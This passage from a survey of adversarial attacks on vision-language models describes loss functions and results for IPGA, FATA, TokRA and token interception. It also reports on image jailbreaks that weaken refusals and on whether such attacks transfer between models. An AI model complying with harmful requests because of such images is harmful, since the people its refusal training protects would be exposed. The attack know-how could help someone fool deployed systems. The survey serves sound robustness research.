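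At that stage the Q-Former can already relate images to text in three ways, and IPGA turns each into a loss. The first loss compares all 32 query outputs with the target caption and raises the similarity of the closest one. The second makes the Q-Former's text component more likely to generate the target caption. The third makes the Q-Former's matching classifier label the image and the target caption as a match. All three also push the image away from its original caption. For attacks on the whole image, IPGA adds a fourth loss that compares the encoder's summary of the image with the target caption.

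Cao and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen COCO caption as its target, using 200 steps and a budget of 8/255. GPT-4 judged whether each reply fully matched the target.

| Targeted success (%) | Projector | Best earlier attack | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5 | 87.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8 | 87.2 |
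| LLaVA (13B) | Linear | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | Linear | 34.2 | 40.4 |

All the attacks in the table, including the earlier ones that ignore the projector, succeeded more often on the Q-Former models than on the LLaVA models, which is further evidence that a Q-Former doesn't make a model immune. IPGA's improvement on LLaVA is only 2.4 points, probably because LLaVA has no Q-Former for the attack to imitate.

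Cao and colleagues describe IPGA as black-box, but in these tests the attacker used the same image encoder as the victim, which makes the attack gray-box by the definitions used here. For the Q-Former models, the attacker also had an earlier version of a closely related projector.

A variant called IPGA-R is meant to change the model's answer to one question while leaving the rest of the image readable to it. It finds the three query outputs most similar to the target text and penalises any change in the other 29. Cao and colleagues tested it on 1,065 images, each with a target question and an unrelated one, keeping only cases where every model had answered both questions correctly on the clean image.

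On InstructBLIP, the penalty raised accuracy on the unrelated questions from 80.5% to 86.0%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong answer 85.8% of the time. On LLaVA, accuracy on the unrelated questions rose only from 74.7% to 76.7%, leaving almost a quarter of those answers wrong. The smaller benefit makes sense, because LLaVA's visual tokens can still change when a Q-Former's outputs are held fixed.

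### Changing tokens on their way to a server

Some systems run the encoder and projector on a phone or other small device, which sends the visual tokens over a network to a language model on a server. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who intercepts those tokens and changes 10% of them. The attacker needs no gradients and leaves the picture untouched, so the attack doesn't use an adversarial image, but it shows how a language model responds when someone damages the projected tokens directly.

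The experiment tested four changes to randomly chosen tokens: shuffling their positions, replacing them with zeros, adding random noise, and reversing their signs. The table shows accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Shuffled | Zeros | Noise | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.5 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 49.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 79.6 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
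| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 27.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.5 |

Reversing a token's signs keeps its length and moves it by exactly twice that length. By the paper's formula, the noise moves a token much further, about 45 times its length in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where each token has about 2,000 numbers. Yet reversing the signs damaged that model far more, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

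The Qwen models scored zero on multiple-choice questions, well below chance, so they must have stopped giving usable answers. LLaVA sometimes did the same under VT-Attack, even on questions unrelated to the image. Only 10 per cent of the tokens were damaged in the Qwen test, so a minority of abnormal vectors can disrupt the whole reply.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two families to their architecture and the way they combine images with text, but did not test this. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5-4B and 8B share the same general design, yet reversing signs lowered the smaller model's score by 54 points and the larger one's by less than 4. The Qwen models also fail inconsistently. Replacing tokens with zeros ruined the 7B model's performance but barely affected the 72B model's.

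InternVL3.5 is also more sensitive to token order. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled all the tokens, its accuracy on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell from 81–87% to 22–26%. Qwen2.5-VL kept 70–79%. Qwen's tokens may carry enough information about their original positions for the language model to read the text. InternVL3.5 encodes the tiles of a large image separately, so its tokens may not carry information about which tile they came from.

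Choosing the tokens carefully makes the attack stronger in most cases. Zhang and colleagues selected tokens whose reversal would most disturb a simple self-attention calculation, with a penalty for picking only the longest ones. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models report things that aren't there, this lowered InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy to 52.3%, versus 73.4% with random selection. The selection took 36 milliseconds, while sending the tokens over a 5G network took about 1.7 seconds, so the delay would be hard to notice. Standard encryption with integrity checks should stop the attack because the server would reject altered data.

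An attacker who can change only pixels has less freedom, because there may be no image for which the encoder produces a set of tokens with a tenth of them exactly reversed. These results therefore show how the language model handles extreme damage but do not estimate what an adversarial image can do.

### Failures that appear only after compression

Many systems reduce the number of visual tokens to save computation. They might keep 64 of LLaVA's 576, often those that receive the most attention from the class token, or merge similar tokens. An attacker can make such a system discard important tokens without damaging them much.

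Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, built an attack of this kind, called FATA. It finds the 64 patch tokens with the most class-token attention in the clean image and minimises

L = Σᵢ aᵢ + (1 − mean cos(vᵢ, uᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the attention that token i receives in the altered image, and uᵢ and vᵢ are its clean and altered vectors. The first part makes important tokens look unimportant to a compressor. The second keeps them pointing in their original directions, which is the reverse of VEAttack's goal. To use FATA, an attacker needs only the encoder and does not have to know which compressor the system uses or how many tokens it keeps.

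Yan and colleagues tested FATA on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 2/255, four compressors and four sets of 1,000 images. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one, so that the answers depended on the image. For each compressor and set, they used the fewest tokens that preserved at least 80% of the clean accuracy.

They compared FATA with CAA, an attack from *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) that also manipulates which tokens a compressor keeps. The last column covers only questions the model answered correctly on the clean image, with and without compression, and on the altered image without compression.

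| Loss | Share of clean accuracy kept without compression (%) | Answers that became wrong after compression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 66.7 | 32.9 |
| Preserving direction only | 98.5 | 14.5 |
| FATA (both) | 96.3 | 22.1 |
| CAA | 89.8 | 15.7 |

FATA is better hidden than CAA and causes more failures after compression. But the loss that only preserves the tokens' directions already produces 14.5% failures, even though it isn't designed to mislead the compressor. Many of the remaining answers may be so fragile that almost any small change makes them fail once most of the tokens are gone. Adding the attention loss raises the failure rate by about eight points.

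The damage grew as the compressor kept fewer tokens. With all 576 tokens, average accuracy was 93.2% on clean images and 89.7% on FATA images, a gap of 3.5 points. The gap was 9.3 points with 64 tokens and 15.6 points with 16. The damage also depended on the compressor. On TextVQA with 192 tokens, FATA lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 83.3% with VisionZip and from 84.5% to 60.4% with PruMerge.

In these tests, Yan and colleagues refilled all 576 positions after compression with copies of the surviving tokens, so the language model received a sequence of the usual length. A deployed compressor would normally pass on the shorter sequence, so its failure rate might differ.

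Adapted versions of FATA also worked on newer models. After compression, 46.4% of eligible answers became wrong on Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% on InternVL3.5-8B. These rates are not directly comparable with LLaVA's 22.1% because the compression was more severe. On Qwen3.5, the compression lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.6% to 65.1%.

A developer who tests only the uncompressed model could miss this weakness. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes an attack meant to cause the same kind of selective failure, again with access only to the encoder. It also describes a pruning method that helps the defender by removing tokens that do not fit the rest of the image.

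## Wrong descriptions, substituted content and refusal failures

The failures described so far are all wrong answers to harmless questions. Papers often summarise them with a single attack success rate, and some use the same term when an altered image makes a model comply with a harmful request. An attack success rate can therefore refer to wrong descriptions, substituted content or refusal failures.

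| Outcome | What the model does | What a test has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | Describes something other than what the picture shows | Whether the reply fits the picture |
| Substituted content | Reports content that the attacker chose in advance | Whether that content appears and the original has gone |
| Refusal failure | Complies with a harmful request it would normally decline | Whether it declines the same request with an ordinary picture |

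Substituted content is one kind of wrong description, but most wrong descriptions contain nothing the attacker chose. Refusal failure is independent of both, because a model can comply with or refuse a harmful request whether or not it describes the picture correctly.

### Harm without a refusal failure

Suppose a hospital uses a vision-language model to look for tumours in 1,000 scans, 20 of which show one. If an untargeted attack leaves the model unable to read the scans, so that it answers "no" every time, it will miss all 20 tumours. Its accuracy will still be 98%, so an average score could hide the failure.

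A content moderation system has a similar weakness if it asks a model whether a picture shows violence, because the attacker only needs to change the answer to "no". Substituted content would be harder to notice than the same few words repeated over and over, because a moderator who reads a fluent description of a birthday party has less reason to check the picture.

The hospital and moderation examples are hypothetical. Zini and colleagues name both fields among those at risk, as does *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026), but neither group ran experiments in them. There is some direct evidence for driving. Zini and colleagues cite another group's physical trials, in which an attack through the whole model made vehicles deviate from their intended paths 70% of the time.

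In all these cases, someone asks a harmless question and the model answers it, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help.

### Erasing content is easier than replacing it

Zini and colleagues found a gap between untargeted and targeted success that varied widely between models. The smaller budget in the table, 0.05, is about 13/255.

| Success rate (%) | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
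|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The untargeted attack succeeded on 93% of Phi-3.5-Vision's images, so the model's visual tokens are easy to damage, even though the targeted attack could not steer them. Zini and colleagues describe the model as highly robust to the targeted attack. That attack's 2% success rate may even be chance, since a random pairing will sometimes match two pictures with similar descriptions.

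Quadrupling the pixel-change budget raised the targeted rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 9.2% to 25.0% but made little difference on the other three models, so the size of the changes is unlikely to be the only obstacle. The attack ran for only 50 steps and used squared distance, which did much less damage than cosine similarity in VEAttack's tests.

Replacement is also harder in principle. The target picture produces suitable visual tokens, but it differs from the source by far more than the perturbation budget allows. The attacker has to find an image that produces similar tokens and still looks like the source.

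### Changed answers and delivered content

Liu and Lao measured the difference between changing a model's reply and controlling it. They chose seven short phrases, including a web address and an advertising slogan, and tried to make models use them when answering ordinary questions about a picture.

A text-comparison program counted each reply as changed if it was less than 85% similar to the reply for the clean picture. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged how much the answer had changed and whether it contained any of the attacker's content. A third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, whose replies never changed, so the table also gives the results without BLIP-2.

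| Share of reply pairs (%) | All 6,615 pairs | Without BLIP-2 (4,410 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changed | 66.4 | 99.5 |
| Answer changed substantially or completely | 46.6 | 70.0 |
| Any of the attacker's content | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| The attacker's phrase, exactly or nearly | 0.030 | 0.045 |

The 66.4% figure includes replies that describe the same thing in different words. On Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, the program counted every reply as changed, while the judge found a substantial change in 56% of them. Random noise of the same size would probably change the wording of many replies too.

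The attacker's content appeared in 50 replies. Two contained the phrase itself, 17 something closely related, and 31 only a fragment on the same theme. In one of the 17, the attacker's phrase was a request for a card number, and the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. A model that misreads a bill might mention such details whatever phrase the attacker had chosen, so some of the 48 inexact matches may be coincidences.

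Liu and Lao report that the successes cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would not look out of place. The clearest cases fit this pattern, but across all 50 the rate was almost the same for the four screenshots and documents (0.77%) as for the three photographs (0.74%).

The judging adds uncertainty. Liu and Lao say they calibrated DeepSeek against a human labeller, but the labels came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models' labels agreed well, which does not rule out shared mistakes.

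The low rate of delivered content may also be specific to this attack, because the pretrained network that turned each artificial image into faint noise probably removed much of the phrase. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, instead optimised the final image directly, using gradients from the whole model, and made LLaVA and three other models output exact sentences in about 90% of trials. The ratio of almost 90 changed replies for every one with the attacker's content therefore applies only to Liu and Lao's method.

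### Aligning every visual token with a target image

A model that recites a chosen sentence in reply to one prompt may still describe the original picture in reply to another. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar designed an attack called TokRA (token-level representation alignment) to replace the picture's content for every question. It changes the source image so that each visual token after the projector points in the same direction as the target image's token at the same position. The attacker resizes the two images to match, so that token i covers the same region in both, and minimises

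L = −(1/N) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, gᵢ)

Here hᵢ and gᵢ are the tokens at position i in the altered and target images, and N is the number of tokens. The loss would reach −1 if every token pointed in the same direction as its target token. Unlike VEAttack, TokRA moves each token toward a specific target.

The main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, which passes four sets of visual tokens to its language model. Qwen3-VL-8B feeds in one set alongside the text, as LLaVA does, and adds the other three inside the language model's early layers. The loss averages over all four sets.

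TokRA keeps to the budget without PGD's clipping by setting each pixel change to δ = ε · tanh(r), where r can be any number and tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The attacker adjusts r over 500 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The attack is gray-box in the sense used here because its gradients pass only through the encoder and the projector, though Zhang and colleagues call it white-box.

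An attack succeeds only if the model, in three separate conversations, names the target as the main object, confirms that the target is present and denies that the source is present. If the attack turns a dog into a cat, for example, the model must answer "cat" when asked for the main object, "yes" when asked whether there is a cat and "no" when asked whether there is a dog. Zhang and colleagues tested 469 pairs of COCO images, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

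| Budget | Passes the whole test (%) | Confirms the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7 | 35.0 |
| 4/255 | 38.2 | 80.6 |
| 8/255 | 64.4 | 98.3 |
| 16/255 | 72.0 | – |

At 4/255, the model confirmed the target in four out of five images, but fewer than half of those images passed the whole test. Counting only target confirmations would have more than doubled the attack's measured success rate. In many of the failures, the model's answers mixed the source with the target.

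These results suggest that the targeted rates of Zini and colleagues understate what an encoder attack can do. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TokRA passed the strict test on 33.0% of images at 4/255 and 66.1% at 8/255. The attack by Zini and colleagues reached only 9.2% on the 3B version at about 13/255, on an easier test that required only a matching description. TokRA ran for ten times as many steps and used cosine similarity. Replacing content is still harder than erasing it, but how much harder depends largely on the attack.

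#### Comparisons with other attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared TokRA with an end-to-end attack that tries to make the model name the target when asked for the main object. The end-to-end attack's strict success rate stayed near 24% at perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The attack often made the model name the target but seldom made it deny the source, because its loss has no term for the source.

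The stopping rule probably contributed to the plateau. The attack ends as soon as the target's name becomes the most probable answer, so a larger budget does not lead to further optimisation. An end-to-end attack optimised over several questions, including one about the source, might do better, as CroPA and its multi-prompt baseline did on OpenFlamingo.

By contrast, a version of PA-Attack modified to aim at a target image could remove the source but did not put anything recognisable in its place. As its budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images in which the model denied the source rose from 7.5% to 30.9%, but the model named the target in fewer than 1% of images at every budget.

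That comparison puts PA-Attack at a disadvantage. Each step moved a pixel value by 4/255, so at the two smallest budgets the values jumped from one limit to the other. The attack also aligned only the encoder's final output, which supplies one of Qwen3-VL's four sets of tokens. An ablation of TokRA at 4/255 shows how much this choice matters.

| Tokens aligned with the target | Passes the whole test (%) |
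|---|---|
| All four sets, after the projector | 38.2 |
| All four sets, before the projector | 47.1 |
| Only the set that enters alongside the text | 12.6 |
| Only the three sets added in the early layers | 50.1 |

Aligning the tokens before the projector worked better than aligning them after it, so alignment after the projector is evidently not what makes TokRA strong. Aligning every set was also unnecessary, since aligning only the three added sets gave the best result.

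#### LLaVA-1.5 and video

TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, so Zhang and colleagues report no success rate for that model. LLaVA's single set of visual tokens can't fully explain the failure, because Qwen2.5-VL also has only one.

The number of pixels behind each token may matter more. A LLaVA token covers 14 × 14 pixels, which gives the attacker 588 values to change. A Qwen3-VL token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the attacker can steer it with 3,072 values, about five times as many. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

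IPGA succeeded in about half of its targeted trials on an earlier LLaVA model, so the failure does not show that LLaVA is immune to substitution.

TokRA worked on videos with smaller pixel changes than it needed on still images. At 1/255, where each pixel value can move by only one step up or down, it passed the strict test on 35.9% of 128 video pairs and on almost none of the image pairs. The videos came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

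All of these rates are for a model that receives the exact file the attacker made. Zhang and colleagues saved the images without compression at the resolution the model uses, and did not test whether the attack works after re-encoding or on a second model. They also did not check the judge's decisions against human ones.

### Refusal failures and continuous input

An optimised image can also weaken refusals. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA. A single image made a model more likely to comply with many kinds of harmful request, including kinds that the optimisation had not covered. The LLaVA version contained LLaMA-2-Chat, so the image weakened refusals trained with human feedback.

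Qi and colleagues used an end-to-end attack, which targets particular behaviour in the language model, so their result doesn't show that damaging the encoder's output would have the same effect.

Images are harder to secure than text mainly because an attacker can adjust pixels gradually. An attacker using text has to replace whole words and test each replacement, because a small change to a word's vector produces a vector that matches no word. The text version of Qi and colleagues' attack took about 12 times as much computation and was less effective overall.

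Images also allow far more possible inputs than text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of different 32-token texts has 145 digits. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of near-identical versions of one picture has about 417,000 digits. A defender can't list them all, and people will see the same picture in each.

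A third difference is that developers use written examples to teach a language model to refuse, but visual tokens can take values that no word has. An optimised image may therefore put the model into states that its refusal training did not cover.

These arguments suggest that images are a likely weak point, but they don't prove that text is safer. Qi and colleagues note that better methods of searching through text could narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues found that random noise in an image changed a model's output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. But noise and synonym replacements can't be measured on a common scale, so the result depends partly on how much of each they used.

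LLaVA is also a poor model for measuring refusal failures, because it often complies without an attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it complied with more than 40% of the harmful requests in two collections when the image was unaltered. The other three models complied with between 0.6% and 14%. Part of a high attack success rate on LLaVA may therefore come from requests it would have answered anyway.

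### Whether damaged tokens alone weaken refusals

VT-Attack and VEAttack did not test refusals. Damaged visual tokens might weaken refusals by giving the language model inputs unlike those it was trained on, or they might have no effect when the request is unrelated to the image. The closest evidence comes from experiments with blank and noisy images.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested 17 open models, five of them with their reasoning mode both on and off, giving 22 settings. They sent each model 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a plain white image. The image clearly changed the model's willingness to refuse in 17 settings, making it refuse more in 10 and less in 7.

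Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B moved in opposite directions. Both came from the developers of VLGuard, a dataset for safety training.

| Requests refused (%) | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 |

A model might refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at recognising them or because it has become less willing to refuse anything. Zhang, Feng and colleagues separated these explanations with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

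d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a higher c means it refuses less overall.

With the blank image, the Clean version refused far fewer requests of both kinds, and c rose from 0.25 to 1.10. It told the two kinds apart about as well as before, with d′ going from 1.11 to 1.12.

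Most of this effect on harmful requests came through the visual tokens. When the researchers stopped later positions in the language model from attending to those tokens, the Clean version refused 55% of harmful requests, up from 29% and close to the 61% it refused with text alone. In most of the 22 settings, an ordinary photograph changed the refusal rate about as much as the blank image did.

Researchers who claim that an altered image weakens refusals therefore need to compare it with an unaltered image. If they compare it only with a text-only prompt, they may credit the attack with an effect that any image would have had. Zhang, Feng and colleagues counted refusals but did not check whether the answers were harmful, so the fall in refusals is an upper limit on the increase in harmful answers.

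Experiments with random noise provide weaker evidence. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added noise to images and gave three models 1,200 text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The share of toxic replies rose from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2-8B, and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The increase on LLaVA could be due to chance with this number of prompts. The test measures toxic language, which a model can produce without complying with a request it would normally refuse.

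A blank image produces undamaged tokens that represent a white surface, and random noise damages tokens much less efficiently than VT-Attack does. Whether heavy damage alone weakens refusals is still unknown. To test this directly, researchers could send the same harmful requests with a VT-Attack image, the original image, and the original image with random noise. They would also need to score garbled replies separately, because a program that only checks for refusals would count them as compliance.

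### Whether these images transfer between models

Images that weaken refusals in one model usually fail on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that found almost no transfer, even with images optimised on eight models at once. Text attacks did transfer in the paper's own tests on a set of related vision-language models, although success on a new model varied from 0% to 100%.

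In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that adversarial images transferred to some extent between their three models. On LLaVA, however, images made on the other two models raised the share of toxic replies by at most about a quarter as much as images made on LLaVA itself. That figure is based on the strongest of several images for each pair of models, so a typical image would have had a smaller effect.

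Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with a simple case. Suppose two networks always give the same output, but one's internal representation of the input is a rotated copy of the other's. A change to the shared input has the same effect on both outputs. If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the effect is w · δ in the first network and w · Qδ in the second, where w holds the output weights and Q is the rotation.

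When the attacker chooses the best δ for the first network, a random rotation in H dimensions typically makes the second effect √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first. This is about 1.2% for LLaVA's visual tokens, which have 4,096 dimensions after the projector. The second effect is also as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, an image acts like an internal change, because the language model receives only projected tokens and each model's projector produces different ones. This argument is needed because an attacker changes pixels, which are a shared input, so the proof alone might suggest that image attacks should transfer between models.

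Their measurements support this argument. Among models with vectors of the same length, they found no pair that produced similar tokens after the projector for the same pictures. The attack did transfer when they bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the projected tokens directly. The language models therefore seem to respond to such tokens in similar ways, but an attacker who controls only pixels can't easily produce the same tokens in each model.

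This would also explain why wrong descriptions transfer more easily than refusal failures between models with the same encoder. Weakening refusals probably requires more specific token values than causing a wrong description does, and a different projector would not reproduce those values.

Attacks transfer more easily between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model in several ways and tested 13 versions, whose internal representations remained very similar. Attacks that used optimised vectors in place of words transferred consistently between these versions. The models were text-only, but the result suggests that an image optimised to weaken LLaVA's refusals could also work on products that companies have made by lightly fine-tuning LLaVA.

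## What the attacks show about how vision and language are combined

VT-Attack moves LLaVA's visual tokens far from their original values, and LLaVA then misdescribes the picture. The architecture already guarantees that a changed picture can alter the reply only through these tokens. For the attack to show anything more about how LLaVA's answers depend on the information in the tokens, the reply must have gone wrong because the tokens had lost information about the picture.

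A rival explanation is that the attacks disrupt the language model by giving it unfamiliar vectors, whatever information those vectors carry. LLaVA's developers trained the language model on visual tokens from ordinary images, and an attack may produce vectors unlike any of those.

An experiment on altered tokens helps separate these two causes. Reversing a token's signs destroys no information, since reversing them again restores the original. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues reversed the signs of 10% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual tokens, the model lost almost all of its accuracy. Replacing the same share with zeros, which does destroy their content, lowered accuracy by only about two points. Most of the harm from reversal must therefore have come from the language model's reaction to strange vectors. Pixel changes may not be able to produce such vectors, but this explanation still has to be taken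 seriously.

### Questions that do not need the picture

In VT-Attack, Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA one attacked image and asked four questions unrelated to it. When asked what artificial intelligence is and how to bake a cake, LLaVA produced strings of fragments such as "in the a". It repeated "the question" when asked why leaves change colour, and when asked for the capital of France, it replied that a person was holding a red glass ball.

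The model doesn't need a picture to name the capital of France, so lost visual information can't explain these failures. The attacked tokens must have interfered with how the language model used the question or its own knowledge. The reply about the glass ball differs in kind from the other three failures because it is a grammatical sentence that reads like a caption. The model could still write, but it no longer answered the question.

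However, the evidence is thin, with only four replies to questions about one image. Wang and colleagues don't show replies to the same questions with the original image, with random noise or without an image. They consider LLaVA more sensitive than other models to corrupted tokens, but they show no replies from other models to such questions.

One suggested reason that LLaVA is easier to disrupt than other models is its projector, a single linear layer with far fewer parameters than their connecting modules. This explanation was not tested. LLaVA also places hundreds of visual tokens directly in the sequence that the language model reads, while BLIP-2 and its relatives pass on only 32 vectors and OpenFlamingo feeds visual features in through separate attention layers. Either difference could also make LLaVA easier to disrupt.

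LLaVA-1.5 is a partial check because its projector has two layers with a nonlinearity between them. Its very low VQAv2 score under VT-Attack suggests that it, too, often failed to give a usable answer. If so, a larger, nonlinear projector did not prevent the breakdown. A proper test would be to train two versions of LLaVA that differ only in the projector and ask both the same unrelated questions.

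### Controls that separate the two explanations

Four controls would help to separate lost information from disruption. Each replaces the attacked tokens with a different input.

| Input to the language model | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Tokens with random changes as large as the attack's | Whether any change of that size ruins the answer |
| Average tokens in place of the originals | Whether the answer fails when content disappears but the vectors stay familiar |
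| Tokens from another image | Whether the answer follows the new content |
| No image | How well the model does by guessing |

#### Random changes

Researchers have mostly run the first control on pixels instead of tokens. In Wang and colleagues' tests, random pixel noise hardly affected the captions. But such noise moves the visual tokens much less than an attack does, so the comparison cannot show how the language model would respond to moving the tokens randomly by as much as an attack does.

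To match the size exactly, one could record how far VT-Attack moves each token, then add a random vector of the same length to the clean token. If the model still answered correctly, a large movement alone would not be enough to disrupt it. VEAttack's results already suggest this, since its Euclidean version maximises the distance moved but does far less damage than its cosine version.

#### Average tokens

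Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough version of the second control in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, a study of how LLaVA works rather than how to attack it. They replaced selected tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. This average token carries no information about the picture, but its vector length is typical of a visual token, so it is less likely than a vector of zeros to disrupt the language model.

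The experiment used pictures that contained one small object of a given kind and in which LLaVA no longer reported the object when noise covered it. This excluded objects that LLaVA could guess from the background. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the image's 576 tokens, made LLaVA omit the object from 72% of the descriptions that had previously mentioned it. It also changed 51% of correct answers to "Is there a … in this image?" and 87% of correct answers to more specific questions, such as what was on the bed. Replacing 40 random tokens changed 2% of descriptions and none of the answers.

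The LLaVA-1.5 test on descriptions and yes-or-no questions seems to have used only about 40 of the collection's 4,318 images, because its percentages are all fractions with a denominator of 39 or 41.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. They asked each model to list the objects in each image and counted how often the list included the right one.

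| Objects named correctly (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens replaced | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Object's tokens | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object's tokens and one ring around them | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Random 8% of tokens | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.1 |
| Random 48% of tokens | 54.8 | 61.3 | 81.7 |

In LLaVA, the object's tokens made up about 8% of the total. Replacing them cut the 7B model's success by two-thirds, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by less than two points. The language model therefore depended on the information in the object's tokens. Disruption can't explain the difference, because both changes put equally familiar vectors into the sequence.

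The tokens surrounding an object also matter, because self-attention in the image encoder lets neighbouring patches pick up information about it. This is probably why LLaVA could still name some objects after their own tokens were removed.

#### Tokens from another image

TokRA, an attack by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar that aligns all of an image's visual tokens with those of a target image, comes close to the third control. When it succeeds, the model names the target even though the attack was not optimised for any question. Disrupting the tokens might produce a wrong answer, but there is no reason to expect that particular one. A successful substitution is therefore much better evidence that the model uses the information in its visual tokens than an untargeted attack is. However, this evidence comes from Qwen models, because TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5.

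Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a more direct version of the same test within one image. They copied randomly chosen tokens from an object into the positions around it, so that an eye might appear below a mouth, and asked the model to draw a box around the object. When the copies added one ring of tokens, the predicted boxes best fitted a box enlarged by one ring, and when they added two rings, a box enlarged by two. The copied tokens were ordinary ones from the same picture, so only their positions were unusual.

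#### No image

If an attack makes a model score lower than it would with no image, it has done more than remove information. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) rescales scores so that these cases are negative, with the complete model at 1 and the model without image information at 0. If a model scores 80 with the image and 40 without it, a score of 60 becomes 0.5 and a score of 30 becomes −0.25.

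Some interventions that removed the image from only part of the language model gave results below 0. Partly processed visual tokens can evidently do more harm than having no visual tokens, even without an attack.

On the question about the capital of France, the attacked LLaVA would almost certainly fall below 0, since a language model of its size can answer that without a picture. For ordinary questions the result is unclear, because Mei and colleagues do not report LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQAv2 score without an image. Their POPE results don't settle this either. They interpret the low F1 under VEAttack as a sign of more hallucination (reports of objects that aren't there), but a model that always answered "no" would have an F1 of 0 without hallucinating anything.

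### Attention weights and hidden states

VEAttack harmed captions more than answers to questions. Mei and colleagues suspected that LLaVA's language model attends less to the image when it answers questions, so they measured the attention from output tokens to other parts of the input.

| Average attention from output tokens | Captioning (COCO) | Question answering (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
| To image tokens | 0.10 | 0.08 |
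| To the user's instruction | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The figures fit their suspicion, but the difference for image tokens is only 0.02. The two tasks also differ in their prompts and reply lengths, which affects how attention is spread. A simpler explanation for the smaller damage to question answering is that a model can often guess an answer, which it can hardly do with a caption.

Attention weights are weak evidence of cause because each weight multiplies a value vector, and the product determines how much one token contributes to another. A token with a weight of 0.08 and a value vector of length 10 contributes a vector of length 0.8. A token with a higher weight of 0.47 but a value vector of length 1 contributes less, a vector of length 0.47.

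Information from the image can also reach the answer through the question tokens, in which case attention to the question is partly attention to the image. Experiments that block attention suggest that this happens in LLaVA, so the higher figure for instructions in question answering does not show that the model relied less on the image.

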